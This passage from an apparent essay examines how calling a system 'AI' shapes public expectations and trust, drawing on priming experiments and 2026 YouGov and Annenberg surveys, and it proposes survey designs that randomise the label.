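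Haigh imagined a world in which companies had kept technical names such as "deep learning", and Langer and colleagues' experiments give him some support. People judged a system called "AI" more competent than one called "machine learning", the study's closest term to "deep learning". But they judged it no more competent than one called a "computer program", and the label did not raise their expectations for any particular kind of task or make them trust the system more. Shoppers were suspicious of the word. If "AI" primes people, it seems to do so by suggesting great potential in general, which doesn't necessarily make them believe a particular answer.

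None of these studies quite tests Haigh's claim, which is about people using a language model. To test it, researchers could give everyone the same model and randomly call it "AI", "language model" or "computer program". They would include some questions that the model gets wrong and count how often people check the answers. If Haigh is right, people in the "AI" group should check less and accept more errors. The 2026 experiment with the flattering chatbot came close to this design, but its comparison group saw no label.

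As AI systems have become more capable, some of what Haigh described as an illusion, the belief in "capabilities they lack", has become a reasonable expectation. Chatbots can now search the web, so a user who assumes that one has looked something up will often be right. A user who expected a language model to solve a hard planning problem would have been wrong in 2023 but often right in 2026.

The label still misleads some people. The best models fail at some things that look easy, as the altered riddles showed, and people who know of the models' successes may be less prepared for these failures. The gap between label and product is widest for products that share only the name "AI" with these models. Workado's customers bought a tool whose accuracy was close to guessing, and advances in the leading models did not improve it. Haigh's warning may therefore now apply better to weak products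 sold as AI than to the leading language models he had in mind.

The label can also lead people to expect too little. Someone who tried a chatbot in 2023, found that it made up facts and gave up may still assume that AI can't be trusted with anything, because the label reminds them of that old product rather than of a film. Researchers who test priming should therefore measure both overestimates and underestimates of what AI can do.

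### Opinion surveys in 2026

By 2026 many Americans could base their views of AI on direct experience. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) surveyed 1,082 US adults in April, asking each about a random selection of 15 tasks.

| Use of AI | Have done it | Would consider it | Would not consider it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the answer to a question | 60% | 14% | 20% |
| Help with work | 29% | 27% | 37% |
| Get product recommendations | 30% | 29% | 33% |
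| Get health advice | 30% | 22% | 42% |
| Get advice on a personal matter | 25% | 19% | 50% |

Willingness varies greatly with the task, as it did in Langer and colleagues' first experiment, although every row concerns "AI". People who refuse to ask AI about a family quarrel may be happy to let it find a recipe, and a single figure for how people feel about AI does not show that difference.

Such surveys can't separate the effect of the word "AI" from the effect of experience with the products. They ask everyone about "AI", so no group answers the same questions about "chatbots" or "computer programs". Respondents also have different things in mind. One may be thinking of a chatbot they use daily at work, another of a customer service line that would not connect them to a person, and a third of *The Terminator*.

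Even people's answers about whether they use AI depend on what they call AI. Search engines now often show an automatically written summary above their results. Someone who reads one has used AI but may not say so, just as most people in 2018 did not think Google Search used AI. A rise in reported use could therefore mean that more people use the products, or that more people recognise them as AI.

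Separating users from non-users helps only a little, because people choose whether to use AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) separates them in two national surveys, one of 1,330 adults in February and March and one of 1,320 in June and July. If users are more favourable, using AI may have improved their opinion of it, or people who already liked the idea may have been the first to try it.

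Changes over time are no easier to interpret. Suppose that users give AI an average of 7 out of 10 and non-users give it 4. If half the public uses it, the overall average is 5.5. If use grows to 70% and the new users come to share the other users' opinion, the average rises to

0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.1

A newspaper might report that "AI" had become a more attractive word, although its effect on each group was exactly the same as before.

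Pollsters could cheaply fix part of this by randomly assigning the term, as Zhang and Dafoe did in 2018. If half the respondents answered about "AI" and half about "chatbots such as ChatGPT", the two halves would have the same experience on average, so any difference in their answers would come from the wording. The two terms would still differ in more than name, because "AI" also brings to mind driverless cars and weapons. To isolate the effect of the name, the survey would have to describe one product in detail and change only what it is called.
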